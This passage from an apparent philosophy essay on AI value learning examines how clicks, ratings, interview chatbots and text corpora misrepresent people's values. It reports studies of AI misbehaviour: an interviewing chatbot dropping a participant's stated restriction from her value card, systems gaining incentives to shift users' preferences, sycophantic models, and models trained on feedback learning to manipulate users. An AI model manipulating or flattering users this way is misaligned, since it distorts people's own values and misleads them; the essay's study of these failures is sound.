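The setting may have contributed. The answer was in the participant's own handwriting, and the experimenter summed it up aloud ("so you do agree that ...?") before the participant explained it. Most people have more reason to trust a form they have just filled in than to suspect a trick. Her arguments may also have been sincere. Zaller's theory that people hold considerations on both sides of an issue predicts that someone against surveillance could find something to say for it. In that case she does hold those considerations, and only the claim that they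 produced her rating is false.

If a value learner is trying to infer why Ana rated a reply highly, her explanation is shaky evidence. But a constructivist needs to know what Ana takes to be a reason. An argument she invented on the spot may show this, as long as she still accepts it later and after thinking about the other side. An interview that ends with her first explanation can't establish whether she does.

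### Judgments without reasons

In other experiments, people keep a judgment after running out of reasons for it. Jonathan Haidt and colleagues called this moral dumbfounding in 2000, after interviewing 30 people. In their best-known story, a brother and sister sleep together once, use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people called this wrong. According to *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology*, the interviewer rejected each harm they mentioned until they stopped offering reasons. For example, the interviewer replied that the contraception ruled out children. The share who found the act acceptable rose only from 20 to 32 per cent.

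Haidt inferred that intuition produced the judgment and the reasons came afterwards. *Stranger than Fiction* treats such reasons as confabulation, in which an ill-grounded explanation leads people to adopt further ill-grounded beliefs, such as the belief that the experience must have damaged the siblings.

But participants may not have believed the story. Real siblings who did this would run serious risks, and a person can reasonably doubt an interviewer's assurance that nothing went wrong. When Edward Royzman and colleagues offered people possible reasons based on harm or on a norm against incest, many endorsed them. Once the researchers excluded those people, few dumbfounded participants remained.

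McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reply in *Just wrong?* that endorsing a reason from a list is different from having it. McHugh's group had earlier estimated that half of Royzman's exclusions were mistaken, and had still found dumbfounded people when using stricter criteria.

In the new studies, participants counted as dumbfounded only if they chose the answer "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason". Half of 42 Chinese students chose it for at least one of four stories, as did 49 per cent of 181 Indian participants. For any single story, the rate was between 11 and 26 per cent in the Indian sample, and between 9 and 19 per cent in a sample of 253 people mainly from the Middle East and North Africa. Dumbfounding occurred in every sample, but for every story more people said they could give a reason than admitted they couldn't.

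Dumbfounding also occurs outside taboos. The Indian participants were dumbfounded most often by a story about pushing a man off a bridge to save five others from a runaway trolley, a case philosophers have argued about for decades. McHugh and colleagues suggest that people learn to classify acts as wrong through repetition, often without discussing why, so they have no reasons to recall when someone asks for them.

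A system that recorded only judgments with reasons attached would lose all of these. Losing some may be right, if people would drop them on reflection. But Rawls never required a considered judgment to come with a reason, and chains of reasons have to stop somewhere. "They are brother and sister" may be someone's whole reason, just as "she is my friend" may be Ana's whole reason for writing a letter. A designer who keeps asking for further reasons risks treating a person's most basic commitments as the least supported.

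Asking people to think about their reasons can also change their judgments. PsyPost's *reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* describes three experiments, with 165, 249 and 503 participants, in which some people thought about reasons before judging dilemmas and others relied on intuition. Those who thought about reasons gave more weight to moral norms, opposing harmful acts and supporting acts that prevented harm. Somebody has to decide whether the reflective or the intuitive judgments should count, and Rawls's conditions favour the reflective ones but don't quite settle the choice.

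### When the interviewer supplies the value

A chatbot that conducts interviews also paraphrases, suggests and sums up. Klingefjord and colleagues published one full transcript that shows how much this can change a participant's answer. In her first message about the Christian girl, the participant wrote that abortion is murder and that the girl should do what Jesus would want. The chatbot asked about the participant's own life, and she described a time in college when she thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion. By the end of the interview, the chatbot had produced a card called "Religious Adherence", which instructs ChatGPT to help users adhere to *their* religious beliefs.

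She accepted the card only for Christians. She explained that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot told her that the card was specific to her and wouldn't guide its conversations with everyone, though the purpose of the study was to build a common standard for AI models. When she refused again, the chatbot asked her to consider only her own conversations with ChatGPT, and she answered "Yes but only with fellow Christians". It thanked her for submitting her value, and the transcript shows no change to the card.

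The card left out her restriction to Christians and her judgment about abortion. The second omission was deliberate, because Klingefjord and colleagues regard statements like "abortion is murder" as ideology and look for the personal value behind them. That is sometimes right, since people repeat slogans they have hardly thought about, but this woman had changed her mind over several years and could say how. On Street's theory, her belief that abortion is wrong is the kind of judgment from which a construction starts. Replacing it with something more tolerant already does part of the constructing, using the designers' ideas of what a value is.

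GPT-4 had more influence in the next stage, which was meant to find out which values people consider wiser. It wrote stories about fictional people who moved from one value to another, such as from inspiring discipline to igniting curiosity, and participants said whether the person had become wiser. GPT-4 was instructed to make each change look like a plausible gain. Klingefjord and colleagues admit that this exposes the results to the model's biases and that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. A simple way to find out would be to show half the participants an equally convincing story about the opposite change.

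Asking people to approve the final wording is a weaker safeguard than it looks. Suppose an interviewer writes 200 cards, half of them wrong, and people accept 95 per cent of the right ones. If they also accept 53 per cent of the wrong ones, the rate at which the people in the park left reversed answers uncorrected, they will approve 148 cards, of which 53 (36 per cent) will be wrong. People might accept wrong cards less often than this, because nobody has forged their handwriting, or more often, because slight errors are harder to spot than reversals.

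People often discover what they think by hearing someone else put it well, so a model's influence isn't always a fault. If Ana adopts a criterion the model suggested and still uses it a month later without reminders from the model, it has become hers. To check whether the ideas on a card are the person's own, a designer could log whether each came first from the person or the model, and have a second model with different suggestions interview the same person. Ideas that turn up in both interviews are more likely to be the person's own. The designer could also show people a few cards that belong to someone else and count how many they accept.

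### Text that people wrote for other purposes

Interviews are slow, and the internet already holds an enormous amount of writing about what is good and bad. But most of the people who wrote it weren't answering a question about their values, and praise in a text doesn't always mean that its author approves.

In Ana's letter, the sentence "Patient journalism is the only kind worth paying for" is an assertion, and if she is sincere, it expresses her own judgment. If she writes "My editor thinks patient journalism is the only kind worth paying for", she is reporting someone else's judgment and may disagree with it. She might also quote the sentence from an advertisement to attack it, or post it as a joke. If she puts it in a conditional ("If patient journalism is the only kind worth paying for, why does nobody pay?"), it doesn't commit her to any view about journalism. Philosophers since Gottlob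 Frege have distinguished the content of a sentence from the act of asserting it, and a system that learns from text has to do the same.

Genre is harder to detect because nothing in the sentence marks it. Someone applying to a newspaper will write that she is passionate about careful journalism whether or not she is, and her reader will discount it. Obituary writers praise the dead, debaters defend the side they are assigned, and encyclopedia editors leave out their own opinions. Such texts are good evidence of what a community expects people to say on these occasions. They reveal little about the writers, except when someone departs from the form, as when a former employer recommending a job candidate praises only his punctuality.

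In *Aligning Large Language Models with Implicit Preferences from User-Generated Content*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) turn ordinary text into training data without making these distinctions. A language model generates a question that a text might answer, then checks that the text does answer it. The model being trained generates several answers, and a second model scores them using the original text as a reference. The highest-scoring answer is labeled "preferred" and the lowest "rejected", and training on these pairs makes answers like the preferred one more likely.

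With 60,000 texts, this worked well as engineering. On a standard set of questions, GPT-4 Turbo rated the trained model's answers above its own 35.9 per cent of the time, after a correction for length. The figure was 26.6 per cent for the same model trained the same way on ordinary prompts, without reference texts. When Tan and colleagues used book reviews from the website Goodreads instead, the model got better at answering questions about books.

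It is less clear that the pairs contain anyone's preferences. The people who wrote the texts never saw the answers, and GPT-4 judged the results. The sources included web pages, questions and answers from Stack Exchange, encyclopedia material, mathematics and computer code. A programmer who posts a sorting routine shows how to sort a list, and perhaps that she likes tidy code, but little about what she values in an answer to a stranger. The method rewards answers that agree with the text, which makes sense when the text is informative but goes wrong when it is a joke. If Ana posted "Eight outrage clips before bed, the perfect end to a day" as a sarcastic complaint, the method could reward an answer that recommends such clips to someone asking how to relax in the evening.

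### Whose attitude a corpus average would be

Individual sentences may matter less than what a model learns from billions of them. Rathje (2024), in *Learning When Not to Measure*, argues that language models have probably inferred norms as well as facts from their corpora, because they couldn't otherwise seem competent in fields such as law and medicine, which require ethical judgment. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the related suggestion that models trained to imitate human text may come close to learning what evaluative words mean.

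Both claims are plausible, but they concern knowledge of norms, and a person can know a norm without holding it. An anthropologist, for example, can predict what will offend her hosts without being offended herself. A value learner could use such knowledge to interpret Ana's letter, since it has to know what people usually mean by "patient" before it can tell what Ana admires. But Ana may not mean what people usually mean, as the 21 different judges of respect show.

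If an AI takes its values from the corpus, however, it is unclear whose values they would be. Rathje reports the pluralists' worry that large corpora embed the standards of the majority and erase those of marginal groups. In a corpus, the majority is of sentences, which need not match a majority of people, and people who write nothing are not counted. If ten enthusiasts each write 60 posts in favour of a policy and 400 other people each write one post against it, 60 per cent of the posts support the policy but only about 2 per cent of the writers do.

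Giving every person one vote would fix the count but would still not produce anyone's standpoint. Consider three people's views on three claims:

| | A free press is vital to democracy | The state should fund whatever is vital to democracy | The state should fund a free press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Her friend | Yes | No | No |
| Her neighbour | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

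Each of the three is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Under Street's procedure, a person in that position would have to revise something. But the majority is not a person, and it has no deeper commitments that could determine which of its three answers to give up. A machine could restore consistency by dropping any one of the majority's three answers, but the machine or its designer would be choosing which one.

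Some constructivists, such as Rawls and Lenman, want principles that many people could share. But on their accounts, people or their representatives consider proposals and accept or reject them. The writers in a corpus wrote at different times and for different readers, and most never considered one another's proposals. An average of their sentences could suggest a rule for people to discuss, but the writers haven't agreed to it.

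## How unsuitable data distorts the values constructed from it

A designer who uses clicks, ratings or a corpus in place of evaluative attitudes can reason correctly from that data and still arrive at values that nobody holds. By Schwartz and Velasco's definition, a person ought to do something if their evaluative attitudes entail doing it, so the error lies in replacing those attitudes with other data.

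Suppose Ana plans to keep up with how her town is run. She believes that only the newspaper covers this and that she can afford to renew her subscription. She renews in every world where those beliefs are true and she carries out her plan, so she ought to renew.

A system that relies on clicks can apply the same test to a different set. It might infer from the late-night record that she plans to watch outrage clips, add the belief that she will miss most of them unless she allows notifications, and conclude that she ought to allow notifications. The logic is as good as before, but it starts from a plan that the system attributed to her.

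Showing Ana the conclusion might not expose the error. Schwartz and Velasco hold that what a person's attitudes entail doesn't depend on what she thinks they entail, so the grass-counter ought to buy a calculator even if she sees no reason to. If Ana protests, a designer can always reply that she hasn't thought it through. She would need to see the premises to point out the one that isn't hers.

A false premise does more damage if it conflicts with a true one. Suppose Ana plans to stay off her phone after ten, and the system wrongly adds a plan to watch clips on it every night after ten. She can't carry out both, so no possible world fits the whole set of plans. Under the strict test, a plan passes if she carries it out in every world that fits. When no world fits, every plan passes, including renewing the newspaper and cancelling it. Schwartz and Velasco's looser test avoids this by ranking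 options, for example by how many of a person's strong values each one satisfies. Data about people often conflict, so a value learner will usually need a ranking like this, but bad data can distort the ranking too.

### Bias that more data does not remove

Suppose a company asks people to score an answer from 0 to 100. Sixty per cent of the scores come from people with a view and average 70. The other 40 per cent are non-attitudes and average 30. The overall mean is 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 30 = 54.

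If individual scores have a standard deviation of 25, the mean of 100 scores has a margin of error of about 5 points. With 10,000 scores the margin shrinks to half a point, so the company can be very confident that the mean is between 53.5 and 54.5. But that mean is still 16 points below the average score of the people who have a view. This error equals the share of non-attitudes times the gap between the two averages, or 0.4 × (30 − 70), and collecting more scores changes neither the share nor the gap.

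A designer who knew the share and average of the non-attitudes could undo the bias, since (54 − 0.4 × 30)/0.6 = 70. She can't get either number from the mean alone, so she would have to estimate them separately, perhaps by repeating questions as Ghafouri and colleagues suggest. Until she does, a company that releases only answers scoring above 60 will withhold this one because of people who had no opinion about it.

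### Weighting by frequency

Ana's record shows that she opened eight clips and two pieces of careful reporting, and it includes one sentence praising patient journalism. Suppose a system treats each opening as a judgment that the item was worth her time, adds the sentence to these judgments, and ranks feeds by how many of the eleven each satisfies. A feed of clips satisfies eight, and a feed of reporting satisfies three. If the system then makes the set coherent by keeping the larger group, it drops the only statement Ana had thought about.

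The number of elements the clicks add to the set depends on how finely someone describes them. A set contains an element only once however often somebody lists it, so one could object to counting all eight openings. If the eight express one plan, to watch clips, and the other two express a plan to read reporting, then reporting wins by two elements to one. But watching the clip about the mayor and watching the clip about the bus strike are different plans, so a more detailed log would restore all eight elements.

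Giving the statement a fixed extra weight helps only until repeated behavior outweighs it. With a weight of w, reporting wins if w + 2 is greater than 8, so w has to exceed 6. If Ana repeats the same ten sessions every week, w has to exceed 24 after four weeks and 312 after a year. To keep quick reactions from dominating, Lerman recommends asking users directly for their reflective preferences and keeping what people do separate from what they want or value.

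Frequency may indicate how strong an attitude is. A man who visits a sick friend every day, for example, shows how much the friendship matters to him. But frequency is weak evidence of an attitude's centrality, which Street also takes into account.

### Lost reasons and circumstances

Suppose Ana chooses her printed local newspaper over clips nine times in ten. In the exponential choice model, the newspaper's score is then ln 9, or about 2.20, higher than the clips'. Unlike the clips, the newspaper covers local affairs and is on paper, and either or both of these features might explain the difference. Any two weights for these features that add up to 2.20 fit her choices equally well. A fitting method that favours small weights will give each feature 1.10.

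Now the system has to choose between a local news website and a printed digest of national stories. Each has one of the two features, so the model scores them equally and predicts that Ana will choose the website half the time. If she cares only about local coverage, she will choose it nine times in ten, but if she only wants to get away from screens, she will choose it one time in ten. Recording the original choice a thousand more times wouldn't separate the two weights, but asking her once why she buys the paper might.

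Data can also leave out the circumstances of a choice. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when people's comparisons depend on a "hidden context", meaning something that affects their answers but isn't in the data, standard reward-model fitting ranks options by Borda count. An option's Borda count reflects how often it beats the others on average.

For example, Ana is tired on 60 per cent of evenings, when she ranks clips first, reporting second and music third. On the other 40 per cent she ranks reporting first, music second and clips third. If the system compares only clips and reporting, clips win 60 per cent of the time and get the higher score. If it also includes music, and every pair comes up equally often, the result changes:

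| Option | Wins against clips | Wins against reporting | Wins against music | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clips | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Reporting | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Music | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The designer has moved reporting into first place just by adding an option, although Ana's attitudes haven't changed and she never ranks music first. A constructivist would want to know whether tired Ana or rested Ana has more authority, but nothing in either version of the data would lead the designer to ask.

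### Influence on the attitudes themselves

So far, Ana's attitudes have stayed fixed while the system learned about them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) recounts that work from 2022 had already described how a recommender system can gain an incentive to shift users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues extended the analysis to AI alignment in general.

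In their model, a person has a cognitive state, which includes her beliefs, her emotions and anything else that affects her evaluations. Each state has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change the state as well as the world. In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, so his reward for seeing one is −100. Seeing it makes him a believer, and his reward for each one after that is +100.

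If doing nothing scores 0, a system that shows Bob conspiracy theories for H steps scores −100 + 100(H − 1), or 100(H − 2). Its total is above 0 from the third step onwards and reaches 800 after ten steps. By Bob's original standards, the same ten steps score −1,000.

Using only Bob's original reward function would protect him from being converted, but if he had started as a believer, the system would have a reason to keep him one and would even draw him back if he began to doubt. Using only his final reward function, which Carroll and colleagues think is close to what ordinary RLHF does, gives the system still more reason to convert him. They compare eight such rules and find that each either permits unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious. One rule allows only behaviour that every self Bob might become would find at least as good as inaction, which in his case leaves only inaction.

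The numbers don't determine which Bob is right. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics can describe influence that seems desirable. For example, it would fit a boy who hates the violin until lessons make him love it.

This case is harder for constructivists than the other three distortions. Street allows attitudes to have any cause, so Bob's new attitudes are as much his as the old ones were, and a system that learns them has made no mistake about him. He may reject them when he learns how he got them, just as Oona set aside a belief that she suspected came from envy. But if nothing in his present outlook counts against them, Street's theory gives no reason to call them mistaken from his present standpoint, and his earlier self could object only from his earlier one.

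Experiments suggest that even a neutral AI can change the values people report. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 Americans to write advice on three real dilemmas, such as whether someone should take a better job in a city away from their partner. Participants filled in a questionnaire about their values after each one. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had been instructed not to recommend anything or promote any value. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text instead.

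After the conversations, people gave more priority to personal interests over social ones, mainly because they cared more about values such as achievement and power. Compared with the readers, they shifted by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a questionnaire with answers from 1 to 6. By the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI, the difference had almost disappeared. The conversations took a median of nearly four minutes longer than the reading, which may account for some of the shift. Still, a system that collected these people's values straight after the conversations would have recorded them as more ambitious than they were one task later.

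The effects of deliberate persuasion may last longer. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then tried to raise ratings below 5 and lower those above it. The high ratings fell from an average of 7.5 to 7.0, and to 6.8 after two weeks. The low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and to 4.7 after two weeks. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than one that avoided moral topics. The sample was small. Because the chatbot usually pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, some of the change could also be extreme answers moving back towards the average on their own, though Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out.

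An AI that learns from people it has influenced can strengthen that influence. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), eleven AI models affirmed users' actions 50 per cent more than humans did. In two experiments, 1,604 participants rated sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to reuse the AI that gave them. Training on such ratings would produce more sycophancy. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) reports simulations in which models trained on user feedback learned to manipulate users into giving positive feedback.

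A system as simple as a ranked list can create a feedback loop without persuading anyone. Lerman describes the MusicLab experiment, in which people chose songs by unknown artists from a list ranked by earlier downloads. Songs that did well early became more visible and attracted more downloads, so different songs became hits in otherwise identical groups. A song's quality, measured separately, was a poor guide to its success. Someone who inferred musical tastes from the downloads would partly have been measuring the effect of the ranking.

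### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that alignment should be about governing how AI systems change people's preferences over time. They use "constructive" roughly as psychologists do, rather than in Street's sense. They propose that a system should try to improve a person's well-being within five constraints:

- **Inner coherence:** it should not set her short-term wants against her longer-term goals and values.
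- **Reflective endorsement:** she should approve of what happened when she looks back on it.
- **Bounded influence:** her preferences should stay within some distance of where they would have gone under a baseline policy, such as minimal intervention.
- **Epistemic integrity:** it should not make the factual beliefs behind her preferences less accurate.
- **Empowerment:** when it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

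Reflective endorsement alone would permit Bob's conversion, because Bob approves of it afterward. Bounded influence could forbid it, but somebody has to set the bound. Suppose a system moves Ana's preferences another 0.1 points from the baseline each week. Kanwal and Tran add up the gap at every step, so after ten weeks the total is 0.1 + 0.2 + … + 1.0, or 5.5. A limit of 5 would stop the drift in the tenth week and a limit of 20 would stop it in the twentieth, but Ana's data don't show which limit is right.

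Kanwal and Tran accept that their framework needs further value commitments about which changes count as improvements, and that a baseline without intervention is inadequate when someone's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. A constructivist might have a more basic worry, because Kanwal and Tran's idea of well-being includes "objective dimensions of human flourishing". Unless Ana's own attitudes support those dimensions, a system that promotes them adds values to hers.

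### Whether coherence repairs bad inputs

A constructivist might hope that the procedure will correct its own inputs, because it revises judgments that conflict. That argument needs three premises:

1. A bad input will conflict with good ones.
2. When they conflict, the procedure will give up the bad one.
3. The result will depend on the inputs, rather than on accidents in how someone runs the procedure.

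The first premise often fails. If non-attitudes lower every score by a similar amount, the scores may still be consistent with each other. An unrecorded reason can't conflict with anything. Bob's new beliefs may also be highly coherent, since a conspiracy theory makes it easy to explain away evidence against it.

The second premise depends on how the procedure weighs its inputs. Ana's statement conflicted with the judgments inferred from her clicks, and those judgments outweighed it.

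*Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) provides evidence against the third premise. In its simulation, a case is a string of yes-or-no features, such as YYNY. A principle consists of a central case and a tolerance, which is the largest share of features on which a case can differ from the central case and still be covered. For example, a principle with YYYY as its central case and a tolerance of 0.25 covers YYYY and the four cases that differ from it in one feature. Agents consider cases one at a time. When an intuition conflicts with an agent's principle, the agent can change the central case, change the tolerance, suppress the intuition or postpone the decision.

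Every agent is sure to reach an equilibrium, but groups of ten agents that started from different principles typically ended with nearly ten different equilibria. Even agents with the same starting principle, intuitions and order of cases could diverge, because they could resolve a conflict in different ways. Agents with more intuitions diverged more, because they had more conflicts to resolve.

Coherence was also poor evidence of good inputs. Baumgaertner and Lassiter assigned intuitions to their agents at random. Agents with very tolerant starting principles often accepted pairs of cases that differed in every feature, but they did so less often when they had more of these random intuitions. A machine could therefore run a similar procedure on noise and produce a coherent set of values.

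The simulation leaves out two ways people correct themselves: its agents never reopen a verdict or discuss their views with one another. Baumgaertner and Lassiter ruled out reopening verdicts to make equilibrium easier to reach, but a person would need to reopen a verdict to repair an early mistake. A Humean constructivist may also be untroubled when different people reach different equilibria. It would be more worrying if the same data about Ana gave different values depending on the order in which a machine processed them. A designer could test for this by running the procedure on the data in many orders and checking which conclusions appear every time.

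Coherence can still correct some errors. Ana can reject the plan to watch clips that the system attributes to her, but only if she takes part, because she has to learn of the plan and compare it with things she cares about more deeply.

### The reply that there was no prior attitude

Others might defend easily collected data by arguing that there is no existing attitude for it to distort. If people form many preferences only when someone asks, Ana may have had no attitude towards the flattering reply before she saw the rating buttons, in which case her thumbs-up can't misrepresent one.

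The reply is right about answers that nobody has a view about. Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, compare measuring constructed preferences to architecture rather than archaeology, because the measurement builds values instead of uncovering them. For such an answer, there is no true average of 70 that a score of 54 misses, and a company that keeps searching for one is wasting its money.

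Some ways of constructing preferences are better than others. Payne and colleagues describe faults that can arise when people construct preferences, and propose a "building code" to reduce them. One fault is the prominence effect, in which people give the most important consideration more weight when choosing between options than when stating what trade-off they would accept. *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* describes a procedure in which people learn a set of judgment tasks, practise them on a familiar decision and then apply them to the real one. The two oyster habitat managers who tried it gave weights that seemed free of the effect. A trial with two people can't establish that the method works, but it shows how elicitations might be compared.

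Even if Ana has no attitude toward this particular reply, she may already care about honesty and kindness. An answer she works out from those concerns is more her own than one that depends on which button was closer.

The reply also makes influence a bigger problem. If asking a question helps create the attitude, the person who writes the question has some control over what Ana will value. This is why Kanwal and Tran say that elicitation is itself an intervention. A company can't defend a leading question by pointing out that Ana had no opinion before it asked.

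### Comparing the remedies

Designers can filter or weight the data, ask people again, or show them the result so they can correct it. Each remedy works against some distortions and requires a value judgment that can't be derived from the data.

| Remedy | What it can reduce | What it can miss | Value judgment it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Bias from non-attitudes | Influence that leaves people with firm views | Which answers count as a person's view |
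| Weighting | Habits overwhelming rare statements | Reasons that nobody recorded | How much a considered statement counts against a habit |
| Asking again | Random answers and short-lived influence | Lasting influence | Whether the earlier or later answer has authority |
| Returning the result | Lost reasons and false premises | Errors that the person accepts | How far her approval settles the matter |

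In the example with a mean of 54, suppose a filter removes three-quarters of the non-attitudes and mistakenly removes a tenth of the real answers. Of every 100 original answers, 54 real answers and 10 non-attitudes remain, and the mean rises to about 64. This is a large improvement if the real answers that the filter removes are typical, but hesitant people's answers may not be.

A designer can keep repeated habits from outweighing Ana's statement by giving all her clicks together a fixed share of the total weight. If the clicks and the statement each get half, another year of the same sessions would make no difference. But with a fixed share, new behaviour counts for less as clicks accumulate, even if it reflects a real change in what she values, so someone has to decide how quickly old clicks should lose their weight.

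Asking again one task later would have removed nearly all of the shift that Rahman and colleagues found, but not the changes that Teng and colleagues still measured after two weeks. Always trusting the later answer would also favour the converted Bob, while always trusting the earlier one would ignore anything Ana had learned in between. Asking Ana why she changed her mind lets her say which answer she stands by.

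Returning the result is the only one of the four that can restore a missing reason, and it works best if Ana sees the premises as well as the conclusion. She could then delete the plan to watch clips and explain why she buys the newspaper. Her approval isn't conclusive, since people often accept answers they never gave, and a persuasive summary could change the attitudes it is meant to report. If the system has filtered out her hesitant answers, it should show her those too, so that she can put back any she still holds.
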